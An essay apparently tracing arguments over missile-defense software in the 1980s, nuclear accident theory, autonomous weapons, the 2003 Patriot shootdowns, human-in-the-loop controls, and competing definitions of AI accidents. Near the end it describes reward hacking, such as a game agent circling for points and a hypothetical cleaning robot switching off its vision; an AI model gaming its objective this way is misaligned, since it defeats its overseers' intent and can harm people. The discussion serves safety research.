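Some officials expected AI to do the work that human programmers could not. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said that new AI systems would write the software and would also have to debug it, according to the email digest *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985).

Parnas had heard such promises throughout his career under the name "automatic programming". In the 1940s the phrase referred to a machine that would punch the right holes in a paper tape when a programmer typed a short code, and later to languages such as FORTRAN. In each case people still had to state what they wanted, and the computer translated the statement into a more detailed form, so better translation could not supply the information missing from SDI's specification.

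Parnas distinguished two meanings of AI, which he called AI-1 and AI-2. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence. AI-2 is a technique in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and write a program that follows them. A speech recognizer that relies on probability theory is AI-1 but not AI-2. Parnas admired some AI-1 work, but he thought each success came from careful study of one problem and offered no general method that SDI could use.

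Parnas thought AI-2 was dangerous because the rules that experts give are often inconsistent, incomplete or wrong. When the program meets a case that its rules do not cover, the programmers add another rule, and after many additions nobody understands the program well enough to predict what it will do. "One never knows when the program will fail," Parnas wrote. Supporters of such programs, known as expert systems, always seemed to cite the same success, a program that chose the components for VAX computers, but Parnas had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. For missile defense, there might also be no experts to ask, because he doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

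AI was also the basis of a separate military program, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed it in 1983 as a five-year, $600 million effort. According to Borning, the agency planned a robot vehicle that could scout and attack, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system that would suggest courses of action and send out orders. He objected that a rule-based battle-management system would probably give useful advice only in situations that the people who wrote its rules had anticipated.

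Jon Jacky criticized both SDI and Strategic Computing in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his writings from 1985 to 1987. He believes his June 1985 article in The Atlantic was the first in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. A later book chapter dealt with the politics of Strategic Computing. DARPA had played a central part in creating American computer science, mostly by funding general research, and Jacky described the tension that followed when it began to ask for weapons. He accused computer scientists who defended the program of rationalizing and evading criticism.

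### McCarthy's reply

The best-known computer scientist on the other side was John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of AI research who had originated some of the main methods for proving that programs meet their specifications. His draft *Statement on SDI*, dated August 7, 1985, responded to reports that Parnas considered the goal unattainable. It also quoted Anthony Ralston, who had told *Science* magazine that there was no prospect in the foreseeable future of writing anything like 10 million correct lines of code.

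McCarthy replied that no principle of computer science sets a limit on the number of correct lines people can write. Some large projects had failed and others had succeeded, depending on ordinary things such as planning, management and money. One success was the program that ran AT&T's telephone switches, which had nearly 50 million lines. In a draft letter written a week earlier, McCarthy (1985) added that the telephone program had 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and that it had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on. (His notes from July, *Computing for SDI* (1985), put the telephone program at only about 10 million lines, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

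The notes also answered the objection about testing, arguing that programmers could simulate attacks more demanding than any real one, prove parts of the program correct, and have computers check the proofs. They argued that any claim about the size or difficulty of the software was premature because nobody had yet chosen the sensors and weapons, and that the system did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

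In messages reprinted in Neumann's digest, McCarthy said he hoped SDI could be made to work but took no position on whether it would. He objected to critics who claimed the authority of computer science for what he saw as a political view, though he admitted he was not familiar with the software engineering literature.

Parnas answered that McCarthy had criticized essays he had not read. Parnas had argued that nobody could know with confidence that the program met its specification and that the specification was the right one. He called this "much weaker and safer" than saying that nobody could write the program, a claim he had not made.

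McCarthy had a good answer to Ralston, but he did not answer this claim. Parnas was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because a reader could easily think he was claiming that the system was impossible to build. The introduction to his essays promised to explain why many computer scientists believed that such systems "cannot be built", and he wrote that he could not build this one even with all the resources he wanted.

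AT&T's program is good evidence that people can make very large programs work, but it is weaker evidence that they could make missile-defense software work. The telephone network carries calls all day, so its engineers soon learn about faults and can correct them. Smith thought people could model the network well, at least if they modeled the connections and not what the callers say. Callers also don't normally try to confuse the switches, whereas an enemy would design decoys to confuse a missile defense.

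A better counterexample came from Martin Moore, a programmer who had written much of the software for destroying stray missiles launched from Cape Canaveral. Nobody could test that system fully without blowing up a missile. If it failed to destroy one heading for a town, thousands of people might die, and if it acted by mistake, it might destroy a space shuttle. Moore judged the risk of failure acceptably low. His example shows that engineers can sometimes have good reason to trust a system they have never fully tested. But the Cape Canaveral system dealt with launches from a known site and faced no enemy trying to defeat it, so its designers had far fewer unknown conditions to allow for.

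### Could a different design rescue the software?

SDI's own advisers accepted more of the criticism than McCarthy did. Jim Horning, a computer scientist, spent a day with Parnas's former panel in August 1985 and reported in Neumann's digest that its members agreed nobody could produce the software with existing techniques. They also agreed that AI, automatic programming and verification would not solve the problem, even in combination. They wanted to see whether they could turn the problem into one that programmers could solve.

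Panel members suggested that each battle station could work largely alone and treat messages from the others as hints. If a station's computer went wrong, it could restart and rebuild its picture of the battle within moments, since it would not need tracks more than 30 minutes old. Members also suggested that operators could put the software in orbit years before the weapons and watch how it behaved, though someone pointed out that this would not test its most important functions. Richard Lipton, a panelist, asked how critics could call a proposal impossible before the panel had decided what to propose.

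Horning doubted that smaller trials would show whether the full system would work. In his experience, every tenfold increase in a program's size brought a new set of problems, so a million-line prototype would be a poor guide to a system of ten million lines. He stopped short of calling missile-defense software impossible, but he expected its builders to sacrifice reliability, because it is less visible than other qualities before a system goes into use.

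The panel became known as the Eastport Study Group. A memorandum at the front of its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes the group's task as devising a computing and communications response to the battle-management problem. According to Borning, the group called software the paramount problem in SDI and recommended a decentralized design. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also defended decentralization, arguing that many small computers with separate programs would be less vulnerable to a catastrophic failure than one large system.

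In Perrow's terms, the Eastport group was proposing to loosen the coupling. Borning replied that a station working alone would have to do everything the whole system did, so its software would be no simpler. The stations would still affect one another. For instance, they would need to share data to tell warheads from decoys, and debris from one station's target could confuse another's sensors. Decentralization would protect the system against the loss of a command center, but much less against a mistaken assumption about decoys that programmers had copied into every station.

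The two sides also disagreed about what would count as success. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally and thought the system had to make nuclear missiles useless. Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, regarded any progress toward missile defense as a major accomplishment, according to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis by Adams, an Air Force captain. If the Soviet Union had launched 10,000 warheads and the system had stopped 90 percent of them, the remaining 1,000 would have destroyed the United States. But a Soviet planner could not have known in advance which targets would survive, and that uncertainty might have deterred the attack.

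This defense of SDI is reasonable if each interception succeeds or fails independently. But an average of 90 percent could also describe a system that stops every missile in nine attacks out of ten and, because of a single software fault, none in the tenth. If leaders gave up other protections because they trusted the shield, they would be taking a much larger risk than the average suggests.

Borning also worried about false alarms. The system might respond to an attack that was not happening, and if it was connected to the rest of the nuclear forces, it could set off alerts on both sides. SDI's director suggested reducing this risk by putting important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis, but Borning observed that a crisis was the worst time for an accidental activation.

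Researchers and contractors went on disagreeing for years. Bowyer, in *Video Review*, summarizes a debate at MIT in which Cohen suggested that the software's size might be an advantage. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that nobody could write software for a system whose specifications they could not know in advance. Around 1988 Harvey Fiala of Rockwell International, an SDI contractor, estimated that an early version would need 8 million lines of code and that AI techniques could provide 32 percent of them. Most of that share would be support software, such as tools for testing and training, and AI techniques could provide only 10 percent of the 3 million lines that would operate the system. Adams reported that some analysts by then expected more than 40 million lines in total. Estimates this far apart suggest that people still had very different systems in mind, which supports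 both McCarthy's point that the requirements were unsettled and Parnas's that nobody could write the specification.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, assessed the proposed missile-defense system in *SDI* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, it concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it. Supporters complained that some newspapers had distorted the finding, which referred to a "significant probability" of such a failure. Nobody ever built the system, as Jacky notes, so the prediction was never tested.

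### Do machine-checked proofs answer the critics?

The objection from size is much weaker now. In 1985 researchers could verify programs of a few hundred lines. In 2026 AI systems produce very large mathematical proofs, and other programs check every step. Parnas distrusted long proofs because nobody except their authors would read them, but automatic checking removes most of that worry. McCarthy was right that there was no limit in principle and that computers would be able to check such proofs. Missile-defense software would still have the complications Parnas described, such as many computers working at once while an enemy destroys some of them. These would make a proof harder to write, but AI may well manage it if somebody can state what kinds of damage the software should survive.

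Smith had explained that mathematics is a special case because mathematicians study abstract structures, so there is hardly any gap between their models and their subject. When an AI system proves a theorem, mathematicians can read the statement and agree that it is the one they wanted. To prove that a warning system reports an attack only when one is happening, someone first has to write a specification that defines an attack in terms of sensor readings. That definition may not account for the next thing that looks like a missile, and a longer or better-checked proof will not reveal the omission.

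AI could still help people write better specifications. Parnas observed that designers often don't know what they want until they can try out a system. If programs and proofs become easy to produce, designers can try many versions of a specification and see what each one allows. They can also ask an AI system to search for results that meet the specification but that nobody would want, such as 1 and 14. Smith himself thought that trying to construct a proof often reveals such mistakes. These methods should work well for software that people can safely use and correct. They would help less with software for detecting or stopping a nuclear attack, because designers couldn't check whether the attack they imagined resembled the real one.

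Whether AI gives computers common sense is harder to judge. A program that searches for any solution that meets a formal specification can return 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. An AI system trained on human writing would probably infer which answer the author meant, so Smith's remark that computers lack common sense is out of date, at least for simple cases like this. But the proof cannot guarantee that the system infers the author's intention correctly, and developers of learned systems also have difficulty stating goals.

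Learned systems also change part of Thompson's argument. He assumed that a computer could judge only the situations its designers had described in advance. A system that learns from examples can respond sensibly to some situations that nobody described, so its designers don't need a complete list. They still need some reason to believe that it will respond well to situations missing from its training. Parnas complained that nobody could predict the behavior of programs grown rule by rule, and his complaint applies to learned systems too. Thompson's other condition, that nobody could correct the mistakes through use, holds however the software is written, because a learned launch-on-warning system would have no more of a second chance than one built in 1985.

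## How did nuclear accident studies enter arguments about AI?

Perrow's and Sagan's ideas reached the debate about AI mainly through people who studied weapons. The computer scientists who criticized SDI in 1985 had made some of the same points, but later writers may have thought of them independently. Citations, acknowledgments and records of meetings are better evidence of influence than similar arguments are, and they show that a small group of researchers read and commented on each other's work from 2014 to 2018.

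### From reactors to autonomous weapons

In 2014 governments were discussing autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without further human approval. They talked mostly about law, ethics and who would be responsible for the attacks. That October John Borrie instead raised the problem of catastrophic accidents in complex systems, at a New York event held by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

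Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cited that talk in his report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and thanked Borrie for comments. He drew on Perrow for his textbook case, Three Mile Island, and cited Sagan on nuclear near-misses. Two months after the report came out, Scharre and Borrie attended an expert meeting that contributed to UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The UNIDIR paper reprints Sagan's table comparing the two theories of accidents.

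In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, extended the argument from weapons to AI in general. He cited Perrow, Sagan, Scharre and Borrie, but none of the main critics of SDI's software. He attributed the UNIDIR paper to Borrie and dated it to 2014, perhaps confusing it with the talk. The UNIDIR paper must be later, because it discusses a computer program's victory over a top Go player in 2016. Scharre's remark that autonomous systems lack "common sense" closely resembles what Smith wrote in 1985, but that doesn't show that Scharre had read Smith's work.

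The link to Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, is looser. He wrote CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), and Scharre hosted its launch, according to CNAS. The report's summary draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems but doesn't name Perrow or Sagan. Danzig mainly argued that deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents. A country that builds better weapons to deter its rivals may therefore run a greater risk of losing control of them. Its rivals will probably copy the technology and may handle it less carefully.

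The UNIDIR paper had already applied Perrow's theory to machine-learning systems. It argued that operators were especially likely to miss interactions in these systems because they did not fully understand what a trained network had learned. Testing could not easily make up for this. Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometers on real roads, and the company still wanted considerably more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons.

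Military aims could also conflict with safety. A commander might order radio silence to surprise the enemy, but operators would then be unable to monitor their own weapons. A commander also would not want those weapons to behave too predictably, since the enemy could exploit that.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre and Maas both cited two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down friendly planes. Scharre had help from John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot since the late 1970s. Scharre later wrote the preface to Hawley's own account, *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017).

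The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. An engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American missile defense of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space, while the Patriot worked lower down, where targets were much easier to misidentify.

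The Army used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991 and was very pleased with it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that relying on it was dangerous, but the paper had no effect. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

On March 24, 2003, a Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. An electronic system that should have identified the plane as friendly also failed, as it had in many training exercises. The crew trusted the computer, and the Patriot shot down the plane, killing both men aboard.

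Accounts differ on what the operator did. Scharre wrote that the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator approved the shot. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, an article based on an interview with Danzig, describes a failure to override the computer in time, which sounds more like automatic mode. The difference matters because many proposals for human control require a person's approval, which did not help in this case if Scharre is right.

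Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. On April 2 a Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and apparently found a U.S. Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

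Hawley called such incidents normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The term fits the second incident better than the first, the loss of the Tornado. In the second, interference, a misunderstood order, a seeker with no real target and the standby rule, a new safeguard, combined in a way that nobody seems to have foreseen. Before the Tornado was lost, the Army already knew that the identification system was unreliable, and Hawley had warned eleven years earlier against trusting the computer too much. Perrow excluded Chernobyl and Bhopal from normal accidents, and by the same reasoning the loss of the Tornado was not one either.

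The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one counts. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly planes, or 18 percent. But the Army had 60 batteries in the field while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 missions, so a Defense Department panel estimated that the Patriots could have observed friendly planes millions of times. If there were two million such observations, the system made a fatal mistake in about one in a million. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to aircraft carriers, testers would have needed about three million error-free observations to show that the rate was below one in a million. A weapon can therefore pass every realistic test and still kill people on its own side in its first large war.

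The Army's response was partly what Sagan would have predicted. A board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order on April 2, although Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer. In 2017, Hawley still judged the training too short and reported that similar incidents kept happening in tests.

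### From a flash crash to a "flash war"

The second case that connected nuclear accidents to AI was the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American share prices lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. Regulators first blamed a program that completed a huge sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours. Other programs, trading faster than people can react, then helped drive prices down. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Independent research suggests that several causes combined.

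In April 2016 Scharre gave a talk called "Flash War" at a UNIDIR event in Geneva. He described how rival autonomous weapons might react to each other in ways their owners did not expect, and escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene. Rivals will not share their programs, so nobody can test in advance how the weapons will interact.

Scharre pointed out that nobody has the authority to halt a war the way regulators can halt trading on a stock market. After the crash, regulators introduced automatic halts for when a price falls too fast, and exchanges used them more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

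The flash crash shows that competing programs can produce a result that few of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence that machines could start a war. Traders had already given their programs the authority to buy and sell. A war could escalate at that speed only if governments gave their weapons the authority to retaliate. Until they do, Schelling's point that decisions cause wars still applies, although leaders might have to decide in a hurry after machines have exchanged fire.

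### Maas's argument

Maas argued that large accidents with AI are inevitable. He began with the opacity of AI systems, many of which are too complex for their operators to understand. Developers can neither prove how a learned system will behave nor test it in every situation it might encounter. When something goes wrong, it may be unclear whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or an attacker. Maas called this a common-mode failure, though the term usually means something else. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near-misses, because people may not know what one looks like in such a system.

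The next premise is that many AI systems are tightly coupled and act very fast, arguably more so than a nuclear reactor. A supervisor may be unable to stop an error in time. Like Perrow and Sagan, Maas thought that extra safeguards, such as software that monitors the system for faults, could themselves cause accidents.

Maas then turned from the technology to the people who run it and their goals besides safety. A developer facing a deadline may not want to report a small anomaly, and a company may hide an incident for fear of revealing how its system works. Rivalry makes all of this worse, because opponents try to deceive or hack each other's systems, speed becomes an advantage, and developers feel pressure to release systems before testing them properly.

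Maas allowed two exceptions, neither of which applies on a battlefield. The first is a system whose decisions take effect slowly. A program that advises courts on prison sentences may be badly biased, but people have to carry out its advice, which gives them time to notice errors. The second is a field, such as health care or transport, where everyone involved wants safe operation, so organizations may share what they learn even if they compete.

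The weakest step is from "prone to accidents" to "inevitable". Suppose that a system has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident every year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

But if people instead learn enough to halve the risk each year, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the chance of ever having an accident is only about 19 percent. Maas's argument therefore depends heavily on the premises about hidden near-misses and secretive companies, which are reasons to think that people will not learn fast enough. Better practice could also change these conditions more easily than the others in the argument.

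Maas's remedies, which he called largely speculative, include making systems less opaque or less tightly coupled, and limiting their speed or independence outside the conditions their designers intended. He also recommended incident reporting, research on explaining AI decisions, and a variety of AI designs, so that one fault would not disable every system at once. Systems with different designs may also interact in more unforeseen ways, a drawback he did not discuss.

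Maas warned regulators not to rely only on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine does. He thought that without other measures, this person might mainly serve to take the blame.

### Does a human in the loop protect?

Scharre had made the best case for keeping human approval of attacks. He compared weapons by how much damage each could do before a person could correct an error. The HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radars, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that someone has chosen. The Harpy can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more likely to hit a friendly radar. A future drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

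Thousands of soldiers are also very unlikely to misjudge a target in exactly the same way, but thousands of copies of one weapon might. In Iraq, human control of the Patriots did not save either plane, but people noticed each mistake and stopped the system from repeating it. The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons, because stopping after the first mistake might be too late.

The main argument against relying on a person is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, describe flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes. They missed problems that the aid did not mention, and they followed its advice even when their training suggested the plane was in danger. (They also write that people had the final say in both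 Patriot accidents, which is doubtful for the second, since the battery was in automatic mode.)

Even careful operators can have reason to defer to a weapon that sometimes makes mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a weapon proposes 1,000 shots, of which 990 are at real attackers and 10 at friendly planes. A good operator vetoes 8 of the 10 mistakes, but also about 50 (5 percent) of the correct shots. Only about one veto in seven is right, and each wrong one may let an enemy missile through. Commanders therefore have a reason to discourage vetoes, and operators have a reason to trust the machine, even though the 8 correct vetoes save lives.

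Operators also struggle to stay attentive. The general who asked for Hawley's help after the shootdowns described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Danzig's objection would hold even for an alert, well-trained operator. In a modern battle, commanders see the enemy mostly through computers that have already combined and interpreted the data, so they cannot check the machine independently. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support his objection, because the officers who caught them had independent sensor data. A person who sees only the machine's conclusion is much less likely to catch an error.

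A Soviet example shows how this can happen before anyone sounds an alarm. The KGB developed a computer model called VRYAN to compare American and Soviet strength and warn when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched their leaders' existing fears. The model's results then reinforced those fears, which encouraged more such reports. Soviet leaders kept full control of their weapons while the information they relied on got worse.

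Better design can help operators question a machine's warnings. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Soviet warning system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike" in 1983, although the satellite had only measured a flash. If the screen had shown "flash", Petrov would have had to work out what it meant, which would have taken time but made it easier to doubt the warning. Petrov doubted it anyway, and later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

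### How automation could make nuclear forces safer

Horowitz and colleagues also argued that automation, used properly, could make nuclear accidents less likely and give leaders more time. Scharre was a co-author, so the paper was more an attempt to work out where automation helps than a reply to the earlier warnings. They mostly meant systems that follow written rules, like an airliner's autopilot, and thought the machine-learning systems of 2019 were too immature for nuclear operations.

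Their best examples involve automating the steps around a decision. American missiles are reportedly aimed at the ocean in peacetime, so that one launched by accident would land there. Leaders could accept this partly because computers can aim the whole force at its wartime targets in about 10 seconds. But Russian missiles reportedly switch back to their wartime targets automatically if someone launches them without a flight plan, which removes most of the protection.

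Former officers disagree about how automatic the Soviet system Perimeter was and whether it ever went into service. By most accounts, once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it could not, and no order to stop arrived within a set time, it gave officers in a bunker the authority to launch.

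Perimeter was apparently meant to let Soviet leaders wait. If they knew that someone would retaliate even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In the algebra given earlier for Schelling's argument, Perimeter reduced L, the extra loss from waiting if an attack is real. The danger was that an accidental nuclear explosion might also cut communications, the same coincidence that nobody at SAC had imagined at Thule. The officers in the bunker would then have had to recognize that the explosion was an accident with very little information.

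Automation is harder to defend when it interprets evidence of an attack. A program can scan far more data than people can and point out unusual activity, which might expose some false alarms. But a machine learning system would need examples of preparations for a surprise nuclear attack to learn the signs, and there are none. That is still true in 2026, although AI is much more capable than it was in 2019.

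Horowitz and colleagues expected most nuclear powers to be cautious about further automation, except those that feared losing their weapons in a first strike. According to their paper, Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, which would make faster automated warning more attractive to them. If the paper is right, the governments most likely to automate also have the most reason to act quickly on a warning.

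### After the Shenzhen talks

Political promises have concentrated on keeping a person involved. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, President Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described is broad enough to cover nuclear weapons. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in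 charge of military AI*, 2026).

A rule that only requires human involvement would be easy to satisfy. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, were involved in both shootdowns. Science advisers to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, raised the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make the information people depend on less reliable (NTI, 2025).

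The two governments took another step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Eight years earlier, Danzig had recommended agreeing on reporting systems and joint contingency plans with rivals, though his recommendation may not have influenced the agreement. Such a channel could help with an accident that both sides can see, such as a stray drone. It would help less with a false warning of a nuclear attack, because leaders who believed missiles were on the way would have little reason to trust a denial from the country that seemed to have fired them.

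## What counts as an accident in machine learning?

When Maas predicted "normal AI accidents" in 2018, he meant accidents in Perrow's sense. By then, many machine-learning researchers were using the word differently. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a 2016 paper by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed five technical problems that could cause accidents in machine-learning systems, and none was about how organizations behave. People with different definitions count different events as accidents and look for different remedies.

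### Three definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of an AI system. The introduction says this poor design can be a wrong objective, carelessness about the learning process, or another machine-learning error. A later section defines accidents more broadly, as cases where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system produces "harmful and unexpected results".

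Perrow defined an accident by the damage to a system, regardless of what its designer wanted. Haimes (2004), in *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts*, quotes his definition of an accident as a failure in a subsystem or the whole system that "damages more than one unit" and so disrupts present or future output. Perrow called an event an incident if the damage stays within a single part or unit, such as a valve or a steam generator, even if the whole plant has to stop. According to *Complexity, Coupling, and Catastrophe* (2010), an engineer's blog post, he then divided accidents by cause. Besides system accidents, he recognized component failure accidents, in which one or more failures follow a sequence that people had anticipated.

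In Leveson's 1995 definition, which Peter Ladkin quotes, an accident is "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)" and causes at least a specified level of loss. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which losses count. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* includes damage to a company's reputation, a delayed product launch, and even losses that an attacker causes on purpose. Her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* traces accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of safety-related constraints". At a chemical reactor in England, for example, the software should always have opened the cooling-water valve before the catalyst valve.

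### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because its objective covers only cleaning, and that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | The robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision |
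| Scalable oversight | The robot throws away someone's phone because asking people about every object would take too long |
| Safe exploration | The robot tries out a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The robot learned its job in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office |

Side effects and reward hacking occur when the designer has chosen the wrong objective. The oversight problem occurs when the designer can recognize good behavior but lacks the resources to check it often. In the last two cases the objective may be right, but the robot does harm while learning or has learned from the wrong examples.

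The discussion of side effects comes close to Leveson's idea of constraints. Amodei and colleagues wrote that designers usually want a robot to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Nobody can list every vase, so they considered a general penalty for changing things. In simplified form, the robot would try to maximize

task reward − λ × (change to the environment),

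where λ is a number that sets how much the change matters. If the robot measures change from the moment it started, it has a reason to stop other people from moving anything. It could instead compare the room with how the room would look if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box.

### Four events

The definitions classify some fairly simple cases differently. The table applies them to an agent that ignored the boat race it was playing, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, NORAD's faulty chip, and an accurate crime-prediction model in a biased police department.

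| | Amodei and colleagues | Perrow | Leveson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | No, because it did no harm | No | Only if losing the race counts as a loss |
| Uber car | Yes | Yes, a component failure accident | Yes |
| NORAD chip | No, because nothing was learned | Probably an incident | A hazard, unless a false warning counts as a loss |
| Policing model | Depends on what the designer intended | No | Yes, if unfair arrests count as losses |

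The boat race took place in a computer game called CoastRunners. The agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly (DeepMind, 2020). OpenAI, which trained the agent, reported that it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

An agent can score more by circling than by finishing the course. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full course takes two minutes and has 50 blocks worth 10 points each. An agent that completes it earns 500 points, while one that circles and hits three blocks every five seconds earns 720 in the same time. DeepMind notes that extra rewards like these can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In this game, that could mean rewarding the agent for progress toward the finish and subtracting the same amount for going backward, so that a full circle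 earns nothing.

OpenAI called the behavior "harmless and amusing" in a game. It is a clear case of reward hacking, but it doesn't meet the 2016 definition of an accident, which requires harm. Researchers study it because the same mistake could hurt people if the system controlled something in the real world. The remedy is to design a better reward, and Perrow's theory explains little here because nothing broke.

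The Uber car struck Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The operator behind the wheel was watching a video on a mobile device. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

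For Amodei and colleagues, the obvious remedy would be software that recognizes people outside crosswalks. Perrow's definition is harder to apply because the car itself was not badly damaged. But if the system includes the whole testing program, which Uber suspended after the crash, the event did disrupt its output. It was a component failure accident, not a system accident, because Uber knew the software might miss something and had put an operator in the car for that reason. Leveson would ask who was supposed to keep the operator attentive and who was supposed to check the company. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, called for checks of this sort. It asked that companies testing such systems be required to submit safety assessments, according to a letter from the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA (2020).

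How to classify the 1980 chip failure depends on what the system includes. Only a part failed, which makes it an incident. But if the system includes the bomber crews who started their engines, the failure disrupted much more than one unit. Leveson's term "hazard" is more useful here. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes her definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under "worst-case environmental conditions". A false attack warning on SAC's screens fits this definition well, with an international crisis as the worst-case condition. NORAD later adopted the remedy, a constraint that test messages must never look like attack warnings.

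Dobbe discusses predictive policing as a case in which technical corrections to a model aren't enough. In a simplified example, two neighborhoods each have 100 crimes a month. The police send 60 percent of their patrols to the first and 40 percent to the second, and record 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. A model correctly predicts that next month's records will show the same split, so the police divide their patrols the same way again. The model's predictions of recorded crime are always correct, but people in the first neighborhood are 50 percent more likely to be caught for the same conduct.

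This is an accident in the 2016 sense if the designer wanted to predict actual crime and so chose the wrong objective, but not if the goal was to predict police records, since the model then worked as intended. Perrow's definition excludes it because the system's output continues. Leveson's includes it only if whoever lists the losses includes harm to the people arrested.

Dobbe's far more serious example came from the Netherlands, where officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The system discriminated by ethnicity and income, so it had technical faults too. But Dobbe thought the safety constraints should also have included a fair way for families to challenge the accusations, which a better model would not have given them.

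### Did the 2016 paper leave out too much?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases. (Dobbe's 2022 chapter cites a 2020 version.) They agreed that the 2016 vocabulary described some of what went wrong, but thought it focused too much on what developers control, such as the reward and training.

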